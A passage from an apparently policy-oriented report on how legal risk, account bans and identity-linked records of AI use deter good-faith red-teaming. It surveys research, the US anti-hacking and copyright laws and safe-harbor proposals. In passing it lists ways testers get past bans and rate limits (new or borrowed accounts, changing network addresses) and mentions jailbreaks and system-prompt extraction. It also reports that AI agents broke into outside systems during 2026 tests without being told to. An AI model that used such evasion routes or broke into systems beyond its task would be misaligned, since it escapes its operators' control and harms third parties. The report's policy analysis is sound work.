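A simple experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could offer red-teamers the same paid task and randomly assign each one of three notices. The first would say that the AI company keeps their prompts under an account number, the second that it keeps them under a verified legal name, and the third that a government agency also receives a copy. Researchers could then compare the first two groups to measure the effect of identification, and the last two to measure the effect of government retention.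 They would also need to compare the prompts, since cautious testers might accept the task but choose milder attacks.

Recruiting enough people would be difficult. Suppose half of the testers accept the task under the second notice. If government retention reduced acceptance by 5%, the same proportion by which searches fell in the Google study, the share would fall from 50% to 47.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% would require only about 385 per group. An experiment with a few hundred professionals could therefore reveal a large deterrent effect but would probably miss one as small as the change in Google searches.

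## What security and AI researchers report

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from security and AI researchers who have described what deters them. They report fears that someone will sue or prosecute them, that a company will close their accounts, and that a government will learn who they are. These fears are easy to confuse because a single bad experience can involve all three. Researchers have provided plenty of evidence for the first fear and a handful of documented cases for the second. They have provided very little on the third, which is the one a government-retained record would raise.

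### Fear of lawsuits and prosecution

The most detailed study is *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), by Sunoo Park, a computer scientist and lawyer at New York University, and Daniel R. Thomas, who studies security at the University of Strathclyde. They interviewed 36 researchers who had faced legal risk in the United States or the United Kingdom, covering 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. They also spoke to eight professionals, including lawyers, who help researchers in legal trouble. The interviews took place between November 2024 and January 2026 and totaled 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets*, a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers.

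Some participants had abandoned projects, kept findings to themselves or avoided whole areas of research because of legal risk. One said of a conference presentation, "I just bowed and pulled the talk, simple as that." Others carried on. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026), in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, report that participants most often described their work as a public service, and that some felt a duty to report flaws whatever the risk to themselves.

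Researchers who are afraid to report flaws they find may end up "stockpiling", or holding on to unfixed flaws. Three participants said that people had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence. *Above the Parapets* says this is happening "at scale", but 36 interviews can't establish that. Stockpiling could be riskier with AI, because a researcher who finds a jailbreak on a company's chatbot leaves a copy in the company's log. If the log also carried her name, anyone who stole it would have the jailbreak and know whom to approach for more.

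Participants named contract law far more often than anti-hacking law as a source of risk, because testing a system often means breaking its terms of service. Some also worried about being accused of fraud, which can happen when a researcher gives false details, for example to see which advertisements a platform shows to different kinds of people. An AI researcher might similarly pose as a teenager to see how a chatbot responds. An ID check would block that test unless she used someone else's document, which would make an accusation of fraud much more plausible.

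Legal threats harmed researchers even when nobody acted on them. One participant lost weight after receiving threats over graduate research. Another participant spent many months in jail. Researchers who hired their own lawyers were mostly glad they had, because university lawyers sometimes put the university's interests first. People who had worked in both industry and universities generally felt better protected in industry.

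Because Park and Thomas sought out people with experience of legal risk, their study can't show how common that experience is. Park advertised for participants on disclose.io's forum, which probably reached people who already cared about the issue. The study also covers computer science in general, so it doesn't isolate the risks of testing AI.

Three surveys have measured the fear. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* presents a 2016 survey by a working group the agency convened. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, contacted people who had posted on mailing lists about software flaws. Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed security researchers and journalists who cover cybercrime.

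| Survey | Respondents | Fear | Effect on work | Legal threats received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers in 51 countries | 60% gave legal threats as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw | 4% did not usually report flaws, for whatever reason | Not asked |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 49% had feared legal action | About 26% had dropped or changed a project out of that fear | 22% |
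| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers, 22 journalists | No comparable figure | 44% said fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected their work | About half |

The 60% in NTIA's survey had thought of legal threats as a reason to hesitate, but could still have reported the flaw. Most evidently did, since 92% usually reported flaws to the vendor or to a third party such as a coordinating centre. The working group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier in itself but could change how researchers disclose. Its survey was about flaws that people had already found, so it could not measure how often they had decided not to run a test. The group recruited respondents through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that these respondents probably had more experience of disclosure than most.

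Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked respondents to rate five possible reasons for not studying a product, including legal concerns, lack of time and lack of data. More than 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them, and strong agreement was 1.5 times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons on average. The 38% figure is higher than the 26% in the table, partly because some people gave inconsistent answers. A quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying something. They may have been thinking of an employer's caution rather than their own fear.

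Only 8% of the 1,369 people invited completed that survey. Everyone invited had posted on a public mailing list since 2014, so the survey would have missed anyone who had already left the field for fear of legal action. But people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. This is a bigger problem for Doe and Whittaker, who openly advertised their survey as being about threats, and it may explain why they found more than twice as many people who had received a threat.

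Fear of legal action was much more common than litigation. Only two of Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' 110 respondents had been defendants in court. Among those threatened with legal action but not sued, half strongly agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a product, while 29% strongly disagreed. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 63% of those who received a legal threat did not retract or change their work. Some of the others said their employer had made the decision to do so because it did not want to fight a lawsuit.

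*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. A record of their AI use would not deter these academics unless something, such as a request for a passport, made them consider how the record might be used.

Public records show far fewer legal threats than the surveys suggest. *Research Threats*, an archive that disclose.io maintains, listed 75 confirmed incidents in July 2026. About 47 of the 90 researchers in Doe and Whittaker's small survey had received a legal threat. The archive includes only cases that became public, and some settlements forbid researchers to talk, according to *disclose.io/threats*. Volunteers copied many of the older entries from another collection, and disclose.io uses the archive to argue for changes in the law.

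The archive also includes disputes that have little to do with testing, such as the chip designer Arm's complaint about a researcher's web addresses containing the word "arm". Only three entries date from 2024 or later. Companies may be making fewer threats, or fewer cases may have reached the volunteers.

### Fear of losing an account

AI companies can cut off a researcher's access to a model without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had other grounds for the suspensions. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but many researchers were still wary of testing its models.

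The harm from losing an account can outweigh the value of the test that led to it. Midjourney gave no refunds for suspended accounts, and repeated suspensions soon cost one user hundreds of dollars. Researchers also need their accounts for other work, so one risky test can endanger several projects.

That Midjourney user was Reid Southen, the artist who reported its "visual plagiarism problem". He told Xfire, in *Midjourney criticized on social media after concerns were raised about potential infringement*, that other people had posted similar images, but that Midjourney banned him "because I was critical of them". He also noted that the company changed its terms within 48 hours of his report. Longpre and colleagues quote Midjourney's terms, which warn users whose deliberate copyright infringement costs the company money that "we're going to come find You". If Southen is right about the motive,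 Midjourney could single him out without checking his ID because he had criticised it publicly under his own name.

Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher, has given the clearest account of someone stopping this research. He found that Midjourney's image generator would produce nude images from innocent prompts such as "beach party", despite the company's ban on nudity. Anyone could have used the flaw to make nude images of a real person by uploading their photograph. Boucher says in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming* that he published the flaw because Midjourney had no disclosure programme and no private way to report it.

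About two weeks later, the news site The Debrief reproduced the flaw. Midjourney then suspended Boucher's account without an explanation or a chance to appeal. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* confirms this sequence and places the ban less than 24 hours after the site's tests. According to Boucher, the Daily Dot also opened an account and found that Midjourney's filters still did not block similar prompts.

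After Midjourney suspended his account, Boucher did not open another to check whether the company had fixed the flaw, because he had learned that getting around a suspension might expose him to a claim under US copyright law. He became "extremely reluctant" to do similar tests on any platform. He also said he would not have published the flaw if he had known about the legal risk earlier.

Boucher wrote this statement to persuade the US Copyright Office to protect AI red-teamers, so he had a reason to stress how much the law had deterred him. Even so, he described a specific test he had decided not to run. He did not mention fearing that a government would learn his name, and he put his name to a submission to a government office.

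More recent evidence is patchy. In December 2025, Reddit closed a jailbreaking forum with more than 229,000 members, and X changed its rules to make jailbreaking punishable, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Many of the forum's members were probably looking for a less restricted chatbot rather than doing safety research, but testers lost a large public source of jailbreaks. AIAL, an Irish research group, compared the terms of some AI providers, and all of them except Google explicitly prohibited jailbreaking. Those companies therefore have grounds to act against a tester who tries a jailbreak without permission.

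In 2026, Anthropic blocked biology researchers who had evaded its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic did not know whether they were trying to develop a dangerous pathogen. One had reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Although this is not a clear case of a company punishing good-faith research, it suggests that when honest testers hide their identities to avoid leaving a record, their precautions may look like signs of misuse.

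Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often researchers lose their accounts. Anthropic's headline totals for bans and appeals, for example, do not count researchers separately. The known cases show that researchers have reason to fear losing their accounts, but not how many tests that fear prevents.

### Fear of being identified to a government

The older surveys had no direct question about researchers' fear of a government learning their identity. NTIA's questionnaire listed seven other reasons to hesitate before reporting a flaw, including legal threats, an unsupportive employer and becoming a target for attackers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues asked about legal action and gave a company's warning letter and a civil lawsuit as examples.

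Doe and Whittaker came closer because they asked what form the legal threats had taken. Among respondents who said that they or their employer had faced one, 17% (about 13 people) had received a subpoena or another demand for information, and 8% (about six people) mentioned a federal investigation. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena wrote, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." An identity-linked record might cause the same kind of reaction, but this one followed a demand addressed to the researcher personally, which Penney would expect to deter people more than a record does.

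Some people who reported security problems have faced police action or threats of prosecution. One of Park and Thomas's participants described armed police arriving after the participant emailed people to warn them of a security incident. In Malta, four students told the company behind a timetabling app about flaws they had found and asked whether they could get a reward. The company contacted the authorities, and police raided the homes of three of the students and strip-searched them, according to *Research Threats*. In Missouri, a newspaper told a state agency that the agency's website was exposing teachers' personal information. One of the newspaper's journalists then spent four months under threat of prosecution before the prosecutor dropped the case.

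In both the Maltese and Missouri cases, the trouble began when someone reported the flaw. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital-rights group, found the same pattern when it interviewed more than 20 security researchers. Gizmodo quotes its conclusion that disclosure was "a common thread" in nearly every documented case of researchers being treated badly. This could mean that testing without disclosure is fairly safe, or that nobody noticed the unreported tests. A government file of AI prompts would remove some of that safety, because officials could find tests that researchers never disclosed.

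One of Park and Thomas's participants described a university that closed entire research programmes and laid off researchers after pressure from politicians. Others doubted that recent legal improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or guidance that officials can withdraw. These concerns give researchers another reason to fear an old record of their AI use. However, the participants were talking about threats to their research in general, and their accounts do not establish that a list of AI users would change what they test.

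### Researchers who choose to give their names

Most security researchers are willing to identify themselves when they publish. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, 74% of researchers put their names on their reports. In NTIA's survey, 53% expected public acknowledgement when they reported a flaw, while 14% preferred to remain anonymous. Only 15% expected payment, but bug bounties were less common in 2016.

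These figures count against the idea that researchers generally want to hide, but signing a report is different from testing under a verified name. A researcher who signs a report already knows what she found and can ask a lawyer before publishing. If she has to show a passport to open an account, she gives up her anonymity before she starts testing.

The minority who stay anonymous often do so for practical reasons. Some of Doe and Whittaker's respondents who had never received a threat attributed this to publishing anonymously or under their organisation's name. Respondents to the 2017 survey released findings anonymously or passed them to a journalist, and some of Park and Thomas's participants used intermediaries.

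An identity-linked record would weaken such precautions. A company that saw an anonymously published jailbreak could search its logs for the first account to use those words and find the author's legal name. Someone who looks for flaws in ordinary software on her own computer is harder to trace. In May 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published several unfixed flaws in Windows, with code to exploit them. Microsoft responded by mentioning its Digital Crimes Unit and possible cooperation with police, which many security researchers took as a threat. It later said it did not intend to take legal action over legitimate research alone.

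Being known to the authorities can also protect a researcher, and people who investigate criminal gangs may fear being identified by a gang more than by the government. Six of Doe and Whittaker's respondents had received threats of violence they considered credible, and in four of those cases the FBI had warned them. Of all the respondents threatened by criminals, 41% had contacted the police themselves.

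Researchers who identify themselves to a company in advance can ask for permission, which puts them in a much stronger position if the company later sues. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested how well this works by having four established security researchers, two academic and two independent, write to 75 companies and ask to test a product. Two others had agreed to take part but withdrew because they feared retaliation from companies that they dealt with or that funded their work.

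The study's final comparison covers 53 companies. It excludes companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the research team ended early. The academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. Four companies gave permission but asked for editorial control over what the researcher published. Most companies never answered the independent researchers, who had disclosed their identities and what they wanted to test.

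## The laws and terms of service that a record could help enforce

A company can use a log of someone's jailbreaks to close their account, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence if the jailbreaks were illegal. Jailbreaking a chatbot from one's own account usually breaks the company's terms of service, but in the United States it probably breaks neither the main anti-hacking law nor the copyright rules that researchers sought protection from. Criminal law matters more when a tester returns after a ban, reaches other people's data or produces output that is itself illegal.

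### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to get information from a computer by intentionally accessing it "without authorization" or going beyond the access one has. Victims can also sue, usually if the intrusion cost at least $5,000 within a year.

For years, prosecutors argued that people who were allowed to use a computer broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if they used it for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, ignoring a website's terms could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money, although his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to open the database.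 Under the ruling, people exceed authorized access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or folders.

A researcher with a ChatGPT account is in a similar position to Van Buren. If she gets the chatbot to write a scam message, she breaks OpenAI's rules for using a system she may lawfully access. The model writes the message in response to her prompt rather than retrieving it from a restricted file, so it's hard to identify any forbidden part of the computer that she entered. An ordinary jailbreak is therefore probably not unauthorized access.

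Other prompts are riskier because they extract information the company meant to keep from users, such as the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that many chatbots follow. Tricking a chatbot into opening another customer's documents looks even more like entering a closed folder. The Court left open, in a footnote, whether a limit on access has to be technical, like a password, or can also be a rule in a contract. If contracts count, a clause against extracting hidden instructions might make the extraction a crime.

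Returning after a ban is also legally riskier than jailbreaking from an account in good standing. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. But it held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address. A court might not treat an automated ban email like a cease-and-desist letter, and the decision came before *Van Buren*.

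An identity-linked record would help prove such a case. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be prepared to show that the defendant knew the facts that made her access unauthorized. If the banned account and the new one are linked to the same passport, she can hardly claim that somebody else received the ban.

The requirement to prove knowledge also matters for people who test AI agents, which can act on other computers. In 2026, AI companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests, although nobody had told them to. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to the current CFAA for a charge. Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, argued that after several such incidents a company could no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do. By the same reasoning,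 a red-teamer who tests whether an agent will break into other systems would struggle to claim that a break-in surprised her, because her own prompts would show that she thought it possible.

The CFAA applies to someone who uses a chatbot to attack another organisation's system without permission, and the log could be strong evidence. The Justice Department's charging policy lowers the risk of prosecution for good-faith researchers, but it does not stop a company from suing them.

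### Copyright law and the request for an AI exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. An AI company could argue that its software is a copyrighted work and that its safeguards control access to it. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The company could use its log to count jailbreak prompts, and if each prompt counted as a separate act, a researcher who sent forty could owe between $8,000 and $100,000.

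Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses from this ban, advised by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. An exemption already covers good-faith security research, but researchers doubted that it included tests for problems such as bias. In the cycle that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (which lobbies for legal protection for security research) and a group of academics asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to "trustworthiness" research, including tests for discrimination and other harmful output. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. Organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs objected that the exemption might extend to disc players with AI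 in them.

The Register recommended refusal in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), and the Librarian agreed. She accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she did not think section 1201 was what stood in its way. She considered three obstacles that researchers had described:

| Obstacle | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
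|---|---|---|
| Account requirements | They open a new account after a ban or borrow a colleague's | They log in with valid credentials, which most district courts do not regard as circumvention |
| Limits on the rate of requests | They space requests out or change network address | The limit asks users to hold back and does not require them to supply anything to get in |
| Safeguards against harmful output | They write jailbreaks or retrain the model | A jailbreak goes through the system like any other prompt, and countless other prompts get through anyway |

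NTIA, which advises the Copyright Office on exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not entirely about jailbreaks. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a system prompt would be circumvention, because the company had trained the model to keep those instructions secret. The Register disagreed, but the legality of extracting hidden instructions is still uncertain under both copyright law and the CFAA, so testers have reason to get permission first.

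The Register also found little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone. In an August letter, the Hacking Policy Council (2024) had argued that a chilling effect was likely because many people had signed a call for legal protection. The Register wanted examples of research that people had abandoned because of section 1201. The best evidence she had was about bans. One research team ran only limited tests on Ernie, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreaks led to suspension, but the team did not mention fear of a lawsuit.

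Boucher's decision not to retest Midjourney was the sort of example the Register of Copyrights wanted, because he blamed copyright law for it. He expected the Hacking Policy Council to include his statement in its submission, but the Register does not mention it in her analysis. His fear also seems to have been largely mistaken on her reading of the law, because it was about opening a new account after a ban.

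The refusal gave researchers some reassurance. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, as saying that it was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning, because it meant that common AI testing techniques did not violate section 1201 on their own. The Register of Copyrights worried that granting the exemption could do harm by implying that any testing outside it was illegal. A company could still sue and ask a court to disagree, but a researcher could now cite the Office's analysis in her defence.

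Petitions for the next cycle were due in August 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists good-faith security research among the exemptions that people petitioned to renew. In October, the Register announced that she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security exemption should therefore last until October 2030.

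The Office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. In 2024, the Register invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself was holding them back. Her analysis makes that harder to show, because researchers who accept it have less reason to fear the law.

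### Bans under the terms of service

The Register of Copyrights concluded that contracts, and the companies' power to enforce them, were the real barrier to this research. The Hacking Policy Council had told her that AI companies' terms can forbid bypassing safeguards, sending requests too quickly or using automated tools without permission, all of which red-teaming can involve. Opponents pointed out at the hearings that an exemption from copyright law would not have removed these restrictions.

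A company can sue a user for breaching its terms, but it would normally have to show what the breach cost, and most jailbreaks cost the company little. Banning the user is cheaper and doesn't require going to court. The company already has the log, so a government copy would add little to the threat of a lawsuit or ban, and a law that only restricted officials' access to the log would not remove that threat.

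Before identity checks, a banned researcher could often regain access with a different card and phone number. Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, opened two more accounts and finished his project, although Midjourney banned those too. The Register noted that nothing he published showed that the extra accounts had taken much time or money.

Her point is weaker where a company checks IDs, since it can then recognise a banned researcher who applies again. If the researcher borrows a colleague's account, the colleague may lose that account and have her name linked to the jailbreaks. A ban that once interrupted a project could therefore end a researcher's work on that company's models.

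A banned researcher's main remedy is to ask the company to reconsider. Anthropic lets users appeal bans but rejects most appeals. The Hacking Policy Council reported that some researchers fear losing an account with no chance to appeal. In the United States, the constitutional right to due process applies to the government, so a private company doesn't owe a banned user a hearing. She could sue, but she would have a weak case if the contract lets the company close accounts at its discretion.

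### When the output is itself a crime

A red-teamer normally proves that a safeguard has failed by producing the output it should have blocked. When that output is sexual imagery of children, making or keeping it can be a crime whatever her reason. US federal law covers pictures of real abuse, altered pictures of identifiable children, and computer-generated images that viewers could not distinguish from photographs. The Supreme Court struck down an earlier, broader ban on computer-generated images in 2002. A defendant might therefore still raise constitutional objections when no real child is involved, but few researchers would want to risk prosecution to test them.

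Her legal position therefore depends partly on how the model responds. If it refuses, she has no illegal image, though prosecutors can still charge an attempt. If the safeguard fails, she has found a serious flaw but may also have committed an offence. A tester who was deliberately trying to defeat the safeguard would find it hard to argue that she did not knowingly obtain the image, as someone who came across it by accident could. Automated testing adds to the risk, since every success could produce another illegal image. Federal law offers a narrow defence to people who promptly destroy or report a very small number of images, but this is of little use for systematic testing.

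AI companies can't solve this by hiring testers, because employees and contractors are subject to the same criminal law. A company's promise not to sue or ban a tester doesn't bind prosecutors. The proposed copyright exemption would not have helped, even though the Hacking Policy Council gave synthetic child abuse material as an example of output researchers needed to study.

Developers can check safeguards indirectly, for instance by testing whether a model refuses written requests or whether filters have removed known abuse images from its training data. These checks don't show whether a persistent abuser could get past every safeguard. People who want the images will try anyway, and they won't report what works. Legitimate testers therefore know less about these safeguards than about others, even though failures here are among the most harmful.

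The law leaves more room for testing with images of adults. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI fakes, of an identifiable adult without consent. A researcher who tests an image generator with her own photograph and keeps the result private does not break that law. She can report any flaw she finds, although the company may still ban her.

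Researchers who test whether a model will produce sexual abuse images of children face a more immediate risk if their use is linked to their identity, because the abuse reports that US companies must file could then include their legal names. These researchers need a legal way to run the tests. Weakening the record would be a poor remedy, since one purpose of the law is to deter people from making such images.

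### State AI laws and companies' filters

New laws could also affect researchers by changing what AI companies allow. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, published by disclose.io in August 2026, analyzes ten measures in seven states. Four of the measures had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. The ten mainly require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, reduce catastrophic risks and report incidents. None regulates security researchers or makes them liable, but none gives them a safe harbor for good-faith, authorized research using a frontier model either.

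The harm that disclose.io predicts would come from companies' efforts to comply. Most of the measures name cyberattacks as a risk that developers must plan for. A Michigan bill, for example, covers an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the target's owner gave permission. The attack must cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test causes. However, a developer has to act before a disaster happens, so it limits the capabilities that could lead to one. Penetration testers, who look for ways into a client's systems, need many of the same capabilities, and will be blocked along with attackers if the developer's filters cannot distinguish between them.

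disclose.io marks the last step in this argument as an inference. It has no direct evidence that state laws will make filters stricter than they already are. No statute orders a company to filter prompts, and companies were refusing requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted these bills. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on commercial models blocked its staff's first attempts to analyse the attack, and they switched to an open-weight model. Of the four state laws, only California's was in force by then.

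Companies' behaviour since then gives the prediction mixed support. OpenAI and Anthropic have both relaxed some cybersecurity safeguards for vetted users since California's law took effect in January 2026, so legal pressure may lead to more identity checks instead of more refusals. Voluntary draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST suggests monitoring accounts and giving "verified organizations and developers" earlier access to tools for finding vulnerabilities. A company that followed this advice would keep more identity-linked records, and independent researchers would probably wait longest for access.

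Connecticut's law treats authorized testing more carefully than California's does. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that impairs data or a system, so the risk that developers must plan for doesn't include a penetration test done with the owner's permission. California's law instead covers what a model does without meaningful human oversight. This excludes a test that a person directs, but an authorized test that an AI agent runs alone could fit the description, apart from the damage threshold.

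Even in Connecticut, a company may treat an authorized test as misuse and close the tester's account, because the law defines a risk but does not protect researchers from bans. The definition also does little for an uninvited red-teamer testing the chatbot itself, because she has no permission. Congress could remove even this limited benefit by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. disclose.io found no provision for security research in that bill either.

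## Safe harbors for good-faith research

A safe harbor is a rule or promise that protects people who meet its conditions from penalties. Software companies have long offered safe harbors to people who look for security flaws, and since 2024 AI researchers have campaigned for similar protection. Existing safe harbors mostly protect against lawsuits, account bans and criminal charges, and very few restrict what a government may do with a record of who ran a test.

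### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and waive both claims under section 1201 of the copyright law and terms of service that forbid the test. If someone else took the researcher to court, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

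Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise a researcher's account, and would restore it if the company suspended the account by mistake. The company could not restrict research just because the results might hurt its interests.

Some AI companies had already promised not to sue people who found traditional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. The proposal went further by covering any output that a company's usage policy forbids. It would protect someone who got a chatbot to write hate speech, for example, as long as she followed the rules.

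The rules for good-faith research come from computer security. A researcher tests only the systems the company has listed, avoids harming users or disrupting the service, and reports flaws promptly. She then keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she has to stop, report it immediately and delete her copies.

If Midjourney had made the two proposed commitments before its dispute with Boucher, he would have had a private way to report the flaw, a promise that the company would not sue him, and a good claim to get his account back. He would also have had to wait before publishing.

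#### Who decides who qualifies

For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal safe harbor is that the company must not have the sole right to decide whether research was in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that right at the time. Under the proposal, a researcher could justify her conduct in court if a company accused her of misuse.

Courts move too slowly to help a researcher whose account has been suspended, so the proposal offers companies two ways to handle suspensions. One is to let universities, non-profits or public bodies approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own API keys, give access to researchers it trusted and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study data from Meta's social networks. A company could still defeat the purpose by picking only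 friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing power and data, should help choose them.

A company unwilling to share this decision could instead set up an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers. The company would publish its criteria, answer appeals within a fixed time and explain its answers.

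Approval through a university could hide a researcher's name from the AI company, which might see only that a prompt came from the university's key. The university would still know who she was, and a government could ask it for her name. Under an appeals process, a researcher doesn't have to tell anyone about her work unless the company suspends her, but she can't know beforehand whether it will accept her explanation.

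### What AI companies have done since

Several of the authors launched an open letter supporting the proposal with a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed it, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later Klyman and colleagues judged that few had kept that promise.

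After reading a draft of the proposal, and before the letter came out, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". It is not entirely clear which tests these phrases cover. An unaffiliated hobbyist, for instance, might not count as academic. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks on its API if testers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise.

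Other companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government required them to. The companies' lawyers had little reason to recommend a promise that no law required. The researchers therefore asked Congress to protect research on AI platforms through a pending bill that already contained a safe harbor for social media research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI still found that no major developer had comprehensive protections for outside testers.

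#### HackerOne's framework

In January 2026, HackerOne published standard wording that any of its customers can adopt for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. According to HackerOne (2026), the company does not take legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised work.

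HackerOne's framework covers attempts to get past a model's safeguards, which many older safe harbors left out. It says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that if the two sides disagree, they should look to common practice in the field. The company also cannot withdraw the protection afterwards unless there is clear evidence of bad faith.

HackerOne applies its older safe harbor, for ordinary software, to new programmes by default, but customers have to opt in to its AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the AI terms. Even a company that adopts them can leave its chatbot off the list of systems researchers may test, because the safe harbor doesn't change a programme's scope.

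A company can also only authorise tests of AI systems that it owns or controls. Suppose a hospital adopts the framework for an appointment assistant that runs on another company's model. The hospital can promise not to sue someone who jailbreaks the assistant, but it can't make that promise on behalf of the company that built the model.

#### The terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Johnson (2026) reported in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the largest developers have mostly kept outside testing under their own control. OpenAI selects members of its red-teaming network through applications, commissions the work itself, and may ask some members for only five to ten hours a year. Researchers can apply to a separate programme for work on safety and misuse.

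Anthropic's disclosure policy accepts research whose "sole purpose" is to find a flaw that the researcher can report, and it allows only what is "minimally required" to show that the flaw exists. That limit makes sense for a break-in, where one harmless demonstration is enough and a second could hurt somebody, but it fits jailbreaks badly. One success shows that a jailbreak can work, but a researcher who wants to know whether it works 2% or 60% of the time has to run it hundreds of times.

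All three developers have treated jailbreaks differently from ordinary flaws. Google left them out of the reward programme for AI flaws that it launched in October 2025, and asked people to report harmful output through the feedback tools in its products. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for jailbreaks in special contests. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer every question in a set of dangerous biology questions. Such contests pay for testing that might otherwise lead to a ban, but only on subjects the company chooses.

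Participants may also give up the right to publish. OpenAI's biology contest required applicants to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts and findings. Anthropic's general disclosure policy is less restrictive. The company tells researchers not to reveal a flaw without notifying it, but supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. This is close to the 90-day rule in the 2024 proposal, but Johnson mentions no fixed limit on how long a researcher might have to wait.

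Account protection is the weakest part of these arrangements. Neither HackerOne's summary of its framework nor Johnson's description of Anthropic's policy includes a promise to restore a researcher's account. An exemption from the terms of service would help a researcher argue that a ban was unjustified, but automated systems close accounts before she can make that argument.

### What governments offer

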